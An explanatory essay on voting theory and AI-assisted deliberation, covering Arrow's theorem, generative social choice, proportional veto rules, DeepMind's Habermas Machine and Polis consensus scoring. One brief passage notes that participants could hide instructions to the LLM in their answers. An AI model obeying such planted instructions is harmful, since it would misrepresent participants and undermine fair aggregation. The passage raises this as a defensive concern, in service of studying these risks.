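The political scientist William Riker read Arrow's result as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that results depend on the voting rule and the agenda as well as on the voters, so nobody can say what "the will of the people" is. He thought it was enough that elections could still remove bad officials.

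Arrow's theorem doesn't show that combining preferences always fails, because it concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and many actual sets cause no trouble. If 60 citizens, a majority, put medicine first, then medicine is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option head to head. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that the supposed cycles were not there. He also disputes the independence condition, which says that a comparison of two options must ignore what voters think of any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the 2000 US presidential election. It would be odd to use voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln to judge whether they preferred Gore to Bush, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

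A narrower version of Riker's case still holds, and it is awkward for a minister. When preferences do cycle, whether "the people want medicine" is true depends on the rule used to combine them, so she should name the rule.

### Dishonest ballots and inconsistent majorities

The four jobs supporters who moved security to first place may still prefer jobs. They rank medicine last, and medicine was about to win under a count of first choices. If they pretend to prefer security, they get their second choice instead of their third.

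The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently, rules out a complete solution to strategic voting. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, then either one voter always decides the winner, at most two options can ever win, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly said that he meant his own voting method for honest people. It gives options points for each place on the ballot, and voters can easily manipulate it.

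The theorem doesn't show that voters often lie or that lying usually helps them. To benefit from lying, the four voters had to know roughly how the other 96 would vote. An AI system that predicts votes could supply that information, and a campaign could use it to tell supporters how to misreport their views. A model that learns preferences from past ballots would also learn from the insincere ones.

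Even when everyone votes honestly, a group's majority votes can contradict each other if its decision depends on several reasons. For example, three panel members must decide whether to fund an AI tool that reads chest scans. They agree to fund it if, and only if, the tool is accurate enough and hospitals have the staff to treat the extra patients it finds.

| | Accurate enough? | Enough staff? | Fund it? |
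|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for funding and rejects the funding. This is the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Any rule that accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way will sometimes fail to produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgements.

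The panel can vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, but then it funds a tool that two of its three members oppose. If it votes only on the funding, it has no agreed reason to give the hospital that asked. Anyone who uses an LLM to summarise a consultation faces the same choice. The summary could report the majority answer to every question correctly and still describe a position that no consistent person could hold. The individual answers still have meaning, but someone has to choose a procedure for turning them into a recommendation.

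### When opinions fall along a line

Arrow's conditions require a rule that can handle any set of rankings. If people's rankings have some structure, majority voting may work well.

Suppose 101 citizens must set the programme's annual budget at 1, 2 or 3 billion euros. Forty prefer 1 billion, then 2, then 3. Thirty-six prefer 3 billion, then 2, then 1. The other 25 prefer 2 billion. These preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point on it, liking options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Two billion beats 1 billion by 61 votes to 40 and beats 3 billion by 65 to 36.

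Suppose the options can be arranged along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters always produces a ranking without cycles. The winner is the favourite of the *median voter*, who has as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other.

Preferences can be single-peaked only if the options fit on a line. Budgets usually do, though some people would rather spend 3 billion or 1 billion than waste 2 billion on a half-measure. Medicine, jobs and security have no natural order. No order makes a Condorcet cycle single-peaked, which Morreau (2025) suggests checking as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option is nobody's last choice, but in the cycle every option is the last choice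 of about a third of the citizens.

John Dryzek and List argued in 2003 that deliberation could create some of this structure. People who talk an issue through may come to agree on what it is about, even if they still want different things. Imagine that 16 of the 33 jobs supporters learn that the country can buy most of its security tools from allies, and so move medicine above security while keeping jobs first. Medicine now beats security by 51 to 49 and still beats jobs, so it is the Condorcet winner. The share of citizens whose rankings fit on one common line rises from 68 to 83 per cent.

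List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls. They found that participants' rankings moved closer to single-peakedness, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Substantive agreement did not generally increase, so the rankings did not change simply because everyone had adopted the same view.

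This is decent evidence that deliberation makes cycles less likely, but participants both talked and read briefing papers, so the two effects can't be separated. This matters because whoever writes the briefing can suggest which line the options lie on. A paper that presents the AI programme as a question of national strength will order the three ends differently from one that presents it as a question of household income.

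### Asking for more than a ranking

Rankings don't show how much people like each option. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring each person's strength of preference is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The measurements must also be comparable between people, something Dahl thought nobody could observe.

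Grades ask for less. Suppose the citizens in the cycle grade each end as excellent, good, acceptable or poor:

| Citizens | Medicine | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| 33 | Poor | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 32 | Acceptable | Poor | Excellent |

We can line up the 100 grades for each end from top to bottom and take the middle one. Jobs get "good" and the other two get "acceptable", so jobs win and there is no cycle. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into a full voting method. With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their middle grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to grades. Arrow accepted late in life that his theorem did not cover grading.

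But grading puts jobs ahead of medicine even though 67 of the 100 citizens prefer medicine to jobs. The result also depends on what people mean by each grade. If the 35 medicine supporters grade strictly and call jobs "acceptable" instead of "good", all three ends tie. Morreau has shown that if people may have very different thresholds for each grade, grades contain no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

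### A short list in place of a winner

A country could also ask for a short list of statements that together represent the public, rather than a single winner. Parliaments with proportional representation do this with parties. But there are endlessly many possible statements, so no citizen can rate them all.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use an LLM to get round this. With 100 participants and a list of five statements, which they call a slate, the process runs as follows:

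1. Participants explain their views in their own words and rate a few example statements.
2. From these answers, the LLM predicts how any participant would rate any new statement.
3. The LLM writes candidate statements, and an algorithm looks for the one whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. In other words, it looks for the statement that can best satisfy a group of 20.
4. The algorithm adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. It stops when it has five statements.

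The process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*. Each of the *k* statements is assigned to represent *n*/*k* of the *n* participants, give or take rounding. The slate fails if, for some group of at least *n*/*k* people, everyone would give the same possible statement at least a certain rating, but everyone rates their assigned statement below that rating.

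The guarantee follows from the order in which the algorithm works. Suppose 20 people would all rate some missing statement "excellent" or better, and all rate their assigned statements below that. At the start of the round in which the algorithm set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the missing statement was a candidate with 20 ratings of at least "excellent". The algorithm must have chosen a statement that did at least as well, so the 20 people it set aside in that round all rated their assigned statement "excellent" or better. One of them belongs to the original group, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in that group rated their assigned statement below "excellent".

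All this assumes that the LLM predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came to that. On a scale from 0 to 6, its predictions were off by 0.93 on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. It was poor at identifying participants who might agree with each other, so the researchers used a conventional clustering program for that and had the LLM write a statement for each cluster.

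The researchers tried the whole process on abortion policy in August 2024. From the answers of 100 US residents, the system produced three clearly pro-choice statements, one pro-life statement, and one expressing discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating.

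| | Full process | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Statement captures my view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Real people rated real text, and 84 of them chose one of the top two categories, which is impressive on such a divisive subject. But giving GPT-4o all the answers and asking for five statements scored 78, so the elaborate process made only a small improvement. Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a grievance, using each slate's statements as possible replacements for the other's. The largest such group had five members for their slate and nine for the simple one, and it takes 20 to break the guarantee. On this evidence, the guarantee matters less for average quality than for protecting against an LLM that leaves somebody out.

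This safeguard could fail if participants hide instructions to the LLM in their answers, or if the model understands some groups better than others. For high-stakes use, Fish and colleagues propose a check that gives people the final decision. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the slate would be rejected if any participant's statement exposed a group that the slate failed to represent.

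An LLM can read only so many answers at once, so scaling up is a mathematical problem as well as a practical one. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions could take any form, a process that shows the LLM only an eighth of the participants at a time might need an exponentially growing number of requests. If opinions have some structure, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't depend on population size.

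In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop the assumption of a perfect LLM. The guarantee then weakens gradually as the model's errors grow, so a neglected group must be larger or more dissatisfied before it has a valid complaint. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view get nine-tenths of the words. Their software beat four simpler methods on four sets of drug reviews and comments about city improvements, though an LLM had to estimate what the original writers would have thought of the results.

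A slate postpones the decision. For the citizens in the cycle, a slate of three could be one statement for medicine, one for jobs and one for security. That slate would represent the country accurately, but the ministry would still have to decide how to spend its one budget.

### One statement that few would veto

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, drafts a single statement for a whole group and uses votes to choose between drafts. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask what conditions such a statement must meet to count as common ground. A majority vote can't be the test, because 51 per cent could choose something the other 49 per cent detest.

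Their answer is to give every group a power of veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of alternatives to it:

*share of alternatives they all prefer* > 1 − *group's share of the voters* + *ε*.

The test is strictest when the tolerance, *ε* (epsilon), is zero. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can then block a statement if all its members prefer the same 71 per cent of the alternatives to it. The statements that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

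The condition even settles the cycle. If medicine, jobs and security each count as a third of the alternatives and *ε* is zero, a group needs more than two-thirds of the voters to block an end because it prefers one particular alternative. The 67 who prefer medicine to jobs can therefore block jobs, and the 68 who prefer jobs to security can block security, but the 65 who prefer security to medicine can't block medicine. A group that ranks an end last needs more than a third of the voters to block it, and only 33 rank medicine last, so medicine survives. The result is too narrow to mean much, because jobs would survive too if two of the 67 citizens who prefer medicine to jobs changed their minds about that pair.

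A simple procedure can find such a statement among unlimited alternatives. An LLM generates a large batch of statements. The algorithm picks a voter at random, asks which remaining statement she likes least, and deletes it. It repeats this with other voters until one statement is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that this statement is very probably in the core, within the tolerance, and that the number of questions doesn't depend on the size of the population.

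The number of statements needed grows roughly with 1/*ε*², and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For a tolerance of *ε* = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. Thirty would very probably include a suitable one, but nobody could be sure which. No citizen will read 10,800 statements to find the one she likes least, so an LLM would have to answer for her.

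Chooi and colleagues' experiments were much smaller, and the voters were simulated. An LLM played 100 invented Americans, wrote a statement for each on six political topics, and ranked all the statements from each one's point of view. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated the smallest *ε* at which no group among the full 100 could block the rule's choice, so lower is better. These are the averages for abortion:

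| Method | All voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | – |
| LLM writes a statement from the voters' descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| LLM writes a statement knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

A veto rule is expected to do well on a test of vetoes, so the failure of first-choice voting is more informative. It did worse than picking a statement at random on all six topics, presumably because a statement can be the most common first choice even when many other people dislike it. The voting rules also came out in the same order on data from real elections and surveys.

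The column for conservative voters gives reason to worry about letting an LLM write the compromise unaided. The common ground the model proposed was close to the voters' own when the group was mixed. But when all the voters were conservative and the model was given only the topic, its statement on abortion was easier to block than a random one. Adding descriptions of the voters improved the results considerably, but the veto rule still did much better.

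A veto also favours statements that nobody objects to. "AI should benefit everyone" might survive every objection without helping the ministry make decisions about medicine, jobs or security. A group's veto power depends on the share of alternatives it prefers, and therefore on which alternatives the LLM tends to write. A model that wrote ten statements about cyberattacks for every one about hospitals would strengthen the veto of citizens who favour security. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must broadly find the source of statements acceptable. In their experiments, each voter contributed one statement, which gave everyone an equal share in the list as well as in the vote.

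## Can an AI mediator help a group find common ground?

An LLM played all the voters in the veto experiments, so the results can't show whether real people would accept a compromise written by a machine. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, lacks the veto rule's mathematical guarantee, but several thousand people have tried it. Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who connected democracy with the free exchange of reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024.

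The AI acts as a *caucus mediator*, who meets each party to a dispute separately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. In this case, the parties never meet each other.

### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions in the experiments. The process goes like this:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons.
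2. An LLM reads the five opinions and drafts 16 statements for the group.
3. A *reward model*, a fiftieth of the LLM's size, reads one person's opinion and predicts how she would rank the 16 drafts. It does the same for the other four.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same rule picks one.
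6. Each person writes a private criticism of that statement. The LLM drafts new versions with the criticisms in view, and the predicted vote and the real vote take place again.
7. The participants choose between the first statement and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. DeepMind trained both models on earlier sessions with 2,473 people. The LLM learned from group statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model learned from their rankings.

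The rule in steps 4 and 5 is the *Schulze method*, which compares the drafts two at a time. To see why DeepMind didn't just count first choices, imagine that the LLM has written three nearly identical drafts in favour of lowering the voting age (A1, A2 and A3) and one against it (B). The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Participant | Predicted ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| First | A1, A2, A3, B |
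| Second | A2, A1, A3, B |
| Third | A3, A1, A2, B |
| Fourth and fifth | B, A1, A2, A3 |

B has the most first choices, with two against one for each of the others, but three of the five people prefer every A draft to B. In pairwise comparisons, A1 beats B three to two and each of its near-copies four to one, so A1 wins. Near-copies can't split the vote under the Schulze method, which is useful when an LLM writes the candidates, since it may write the same thing several times.

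The Schulze method can also pick a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. Among the 100 citizens, medicine beat jobs with 67 votes, jobs beat security with 68, and security beat medicine with 65. The method counts chains of victories as well as direct ones, and a chain's strength is the number of votes in its weakest victory. Medicine's chain to security through jobs has a strength of 67, which is more than the 65 of security's direct victory, so medicine ranks above security. Medicine also ranks above jobs, because its direct victory has a strength of 67 and jobs can reach medicine only through security, with a strength of 65. Medicine therefore wins, although 65 citizens prefer security to it. A group that saw only the winning statement would not learn that there had been a cycle.

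An earlier version of the machine, from 2022, added up how strongly each person would agree with each draft. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), assessing their own system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, prefer rankings because, much as Dahl argued, strength of feeling is hard to compare and easy to exaggerate. When they tested the system with parts removed, they found that the predicted election contributed most to the statements' popularity, so the machine's success depends more on choosing among drafts than on writing them.

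### Against human mediators

The experiments took place in 2023 and involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly recruited through an online research platform. Groups usually had five members and discussed subjects such as privatising the National Health Service. An LLM generated the discussion questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments.

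To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They gave the mediators some training and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

That is a small lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105. Length affected the ratings, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for it. In 2026 the machine's designers described human mediators as competitive in groups of this size. The machine took seconds and the humans took several minutes, which would matter more to a ministry with ten thousand groups than the difference in quality.

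A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The article's one-page summary also lists an advantage in "perceived fairness", but in the detailed results the judges saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The criticisms in step 6 improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine received them only in some cases. Participants still ranked the statements higher when the machine had received the criticisms.

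These results come from a machine built on Chinchilla, an LLM from 2022. A current model would probably write better drafts, but the machine's success didn't come mainly from its writing, and choosing well among drafts depends on predicting what particular people will accept. The researchers also gave the task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer and larger model, without special training, and it did worse than their trained version of Chinchilla. A government therefore couldn't safely assume that a good general chatbot would match these results.

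### What happened to people's opinions

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one person making that move in one of every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

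Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people would converge just from reading one another's opinions. They had 372 people read and rate the opinions without any mediation, and agreement did not change. This is good evidence that mediated statements have an effect beyond that of reading opinions. It is no evidence that an AI mediator works better than conversation, because the people in this comparison didn't talk to each other either. The human mediators seem to have had a similar effect in the rounds where their statements won, so the convergence may come from private mediation in general.

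It is harder to judge how the machine treats minorities. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions had contributed to the statement's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36. The researchers take this as a sign that the machine avoids the tyranny of the majority.

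The measurement is rough, since the positions of people's written opinions on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the positions they reported. It also doesn't show whether the statement contains the minority's best argument. Although the text moved towards the minority, people's opinions tended to move towards the majority. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of cases and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. This may be because a majority view is easier to accept once the text includes some concessions, but the experiments did not test this.

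### A small citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, the team held a virtual citizens' assembly with the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that runs panels chosen by lot. Two hundred people, representative of the UK in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class, met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. On five of the questions, opinion across the whole assembly also moved in one direction:

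| Position | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the others. Views on Brexit didn't change. The asylum result would worry a politician, because about an hour of mediated discussion turned a minority into a majority.

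The groups' views could have shifted because of deliberation or because of a bias in the AI mediator. Every group used the same system, so a political slant in it would have moved them all the same way. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the statements leaned further towards it. They found a positive link, but it was small enough to be due to chance. This makes a strong slant less likely but doesn't rule out a mild one.

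The assembly also left out the experts and briefing papers that Fishkin's Deliberative Polls provide. The machine does not check facts, so if all five members of a group believe something false about asylum law, it may produce a well-written statement that repeats the error. Without expert evidence, it is hard to tell whether the shift on asylum was an improvement.

There is less evidence from later tests. Tessler and colleagues (2026) mention a 2023 study by Gelauff and others, in which participants rated discussions on Stanford's online polling platform about equally highly whether an AI system or a person moderated them. However, moderating a live discussion is different from drafting a common statement. A year after the original results, a critic wrote that only the designers had tested the Habermas Machine. They have published their questions and data, so other researchers can at least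 check the analysis. Their paper leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if a real political decision depended on the outcome.

### Why people trusted it

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied to the study in Science in May 2025. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its makers tuned the models. They want research on how such perceptions change the outcome.

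From the five rankings on the voting age, the Schulze method selects a statement in favour of lowering the age, but a count of first choices selects one against. The designers chose the method, so a participant would be wrong to believe that the AI had simply discovered what the group had in common.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, discusses a related worry. People judge machines and humans by different standards, and may approve of a machine's statement that they would have questioned if a person had written it. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. It would help to run a simple experiment in which two groups see the same statement, but one is told that a person wrote it.

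The designers' 2026 paper proposes explaining the process and showing people how the reward model predicts they would vote, so that they can correct it. This would clear up much of the misunderstanding and would be worth doing anyway, but it cannot show how much of the original approval depended on that misunderstanding.

### Is it deliberation at all?

Participants in these experiments never replied to one another. Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods, each dealing only with the machine, and says this isn't deliberation. He thinks the friction of meeting opponents teaches people what lies behind a disagreement and leads them to respect each other. The original study measured whether people agreed with statements, but not whether they trusted or understood one another any better.

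Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that the format gives up much of the trust and empathy that can grow face to face, but they point out that it lets people say what they think without worrying about how others in the room will react. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never reported unwanted pressure. They say it is an open empirical question whether a lasting agreement needs personal trust. The answer probably depends on the dispute, since neighbours who must share a street for twenty years need trust more than strangers advising a ministry on how to spend its AI budget.

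Palomo Hernández makes a more thorough critique in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (October 2025). He finds the design's idea of democracy very thin. Participants write twice and evaluate drafts twice, and the machine does the rest. It treats their preferences as inputs, but he argues that deliberation should be where people work out what their preferences should be. He also thinks the designers have misread Habermas, who asked people to argue with a willingness to agree but didn't promise that they would. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Both the result and the procedure should remain open to challenge.

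Some of this is right. A participant can criticise the draft, but she can't ask the person who disagrees with her what he meant, or tell him that his example is wrong. Participants see each other's reasons only in the LLM's paraphrase. They also had no say over the agenda. The examples from which the LLM generated its questions ranged from corporation tax to whether reading horoscopes is good for people, and Palomo Hernández notes that they did not include subjects like regulating big technology companies. He concedes that this is a fault of the experiments more than of the machine, which could also work on questions that citizens had chosen.

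His claim that the machine must produce an agreement or fail is less convincing. A statement can say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people on both sides can endorse it as accurate. The designers' 2026 paper treats this as a proper use of the tool, and describes the results as proposals for people to amend or reject. His charge that the machine just adds up everyone's satisfaction also fits the 2022 version better than the one that uses the Schulze method. Still, the machine learned what to write from what people approved of, and approval of a text is a proxy for common ground. A group can have one without the other.

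Other disagreements come from conflicting interests, and better wording won't resolve them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that deliberative uses of AI tend to assume there are no organised factions competing for power. The five owners of consumer-service firms in Olson's example oppose medicine because they each stand to lose 800 euros, not because they have misunderstood its supporters. A mediator might find a compromise on the budget, but an accurate statement of common ground between the two sides could be very short.

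### What the designers still worry about

Factions also have a reason to misstate their views. The system relies on people writing what they really think, and no voting rule of this kind can be completely safe from strategic voters. Someone who wants a moderate increase in spending might demand an enormous one to pull the statement towards her position. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that the system's complexity makes the effects of this hard to predict, but that people might learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. They call for researchers to attack the system deliberately before anyone relies on it.

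A second problem is that equal votes mean little if the reward model predicts some people's preferences wrongly. It may make more mistakes about people who write in non-standard English, who struggle to express themselves in writing, or who come from groups under-represented in its training data, as people over 65 were. A citizen whom the model misreads still has one vote in the predicted election, but it may go to a draft she dislikes. She can object in the real vote in step 5, but only to the drafts that survived. The designers also prevented exact duplicates among the 16 drafts but took no other steps to make them represent the range of opinion in the group, as a method like generative social choice would.

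The experiments also never went beyond five people per group. With a thousand, the designers expect that a machine optimised for approval might write something short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of the opinions in its summary.

Their most practical suggestion is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then group the tables into ten clusters of ten and look for common ground within each cluster, and finally among the clusters. Residents could check whether their own table's statement was accurate, which is an advantage over one enormous summary.

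But layers can drop minority views, as electoral districts can. Suppose two of the ten residents at each of 100 tables want the programme to pay for dementia care, and each table's statement leaves this out because the other eight are not interested. Two hundred people hold the view, but it doesn't reach the second round. If the same 200 sat together at 20 tables, their view would dominate 20 statements and be much harder to ignore. Whoever assigns the seats would have some of the power of whoever draws district boundaries, and would need to use a published rule or a random draw.

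### Would people turn up?

The participants in the DeepMind experiments had already agreed to take part and received payment for it, whereas citizens invited by a ministry can ignore the invitation.

In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how people react to the prospect of taking part in an online deliberation that uses AI. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, said that AI would do the task, and the other three said that humans would. After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected of the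 deliberation.

| | Humans do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part (%) | 47.4 | 40.0 |
| Expect good deliberation (%) | 56.9 | 47.5 |

The researchers call the difference the *AI penalty*. It was a modest 0.30 points on the seven-point scale for willingness, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute to anything except the mention of AI. Respondents were especially wary of using AI to handle information and arguments, the kind of work the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking, although the researchers think today's AI is arguably worse suited to that. Among people who explained why they had no interest in a session, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans.

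The survey doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, since none of its respondents used an AI mediator. People may well like what the mediator writes once they have tried it and still be put off by an invitation letter that mentions it. The survey also covers only one country, attitudes to AI may have changed since, and saying you are interested in a session is easier than giving up an evening for it.

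The penalty also varied between people, and this matters more than its average size. It depended on people's attitudes to AI, but not on their general attitudes to technology. Each extra point on the researchers' scale of perceived AI risk added 0.13 to the penalty for willingness, while people who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no penalty.

This would be a recruitment problem for any consultation, but in one about what AI should be for, it would also distort the result. Suppose half the public is worried about AI, and 47 per cent of each half would join a panel run by people. If AI ran the panel and the overall rate fell to 40 per cent, with the whole drop coming from the worried half, only 33 per cent of that half would join. They would make up 41 per cent of the panel instead of 50. Organisers could correct for this by asking about attitudes to AI at registration and inviting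 more of the people who are worried. They could also leave a human facilitator in charge to edit the AI's drafts, as Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper. The German survey did not test whether people would find that more acceptable.

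## How are thousands of comments turned into advice for a government?

When people do take part, they can write far more than officials can read. France's national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions online. In Britain, a consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts about three months. Both figures come from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote it with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung after examining 50 cases in 22 countries.

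Governments use software to handle large numbers of comments in two main ways. They can ask people to vote on short statements, so the software only has to sort votes, or they can have an LLM read what people wrote.

### Voting on one another's statements

Polis, an open-source website that dates from 2012, works by voting. A ministry posts a topic and a couple of dozen opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how their software handles the votes:

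1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If two people agreed and one disagreed, everyone who hasn't seen the statement gets ⅓.
2. It reduces the table to a flat map. *Principal component analysis* finds the two combinations of statements on which participants differ most, and these become the axes. People who vote alike end up close together.
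3. It sorts people into groups by *k-means clustering*. The software places a few centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people best.
4. It scores each statement by its support across all the groups.

The score, which Participedia's *Polis* (2023) calls *group-informed consensus*, multiplies one fraction for each group:

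*score* = product over all groups of (1 + *agree votes in the group*) / (2 + *all votes in the group*).

Each fraction is roughly the share of the group that agrees. The extra 1 and 2 matter when there are few votes. With no votes, the fraction is ½, and a single vote in agreement raises it to ⅔ instead of 1. Because the formula multiplies the fractions, low support in any one group lowers the whole score.

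Finland provides real figures to try this on. In September 2025 the Finnish innovation fund Sitra and the consultancy Reaktor asked the public about AI in public services, using a Finnish version of Polis called Voxit. The software sorted 4,667 of the 6,429 participants into an "AI-positive" group of 868 and an "AI-cautious" group of 3,799. The first two columns below come from Sitra's *Summary* of the results, and the other two are derived from them.

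| Statement (shortened) | AI-positive who agree (%) | AI-cautious who agree (%) | Both groups together (%) | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the usefulness of AI regularly | 93 | 95 | 94 | 0.88 |
| Support Finnish and European AI development | 90 | 66 | 73 | 0.59 |
| AI may help assess who needs health care if a human makes the final decision | 89 | 52 | 63 | 0.46 |
| AI must not make decisions that affect livelihood, legal protection or health | 45 | 90 | 77 | 0.40 |
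| I would like an AI doctor on my phone | 63 | 9 | 25 | 0.06 |

About 577 of 648 AI-positive voters agreed with the statement on assessing health-care needs, as did about 802 of 1,542 AI-cautious voters. The score is therefore 578/650 × 803/1,544 = 0.46.

A simple count would put the ban on AI decisions second, with 77 per cent. The cross-group score puts it fourth, because most of the AI-positive group did not support it. The score multiplies the groups' levels of support, which protects the smaller group but weights participants unequally. The 868 AI-positive participants affect the result as much as the 3,799 AI-cautious ones, so each has more than four times the weight, much as a voter in Wyoming outweighs a Californian in the US Senate. That is defensible in a search for common ground, but it isn't one person, one vote. *Computing Consensus* (2026) observes that technologists who claim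 AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. The choice to multiply the groups' support is an example.

The scores also shrink as the number of groups grows. Support of 70 per cent in every group gives about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so a ministry can't compare scores from different consultations.

### How solid are the groups?

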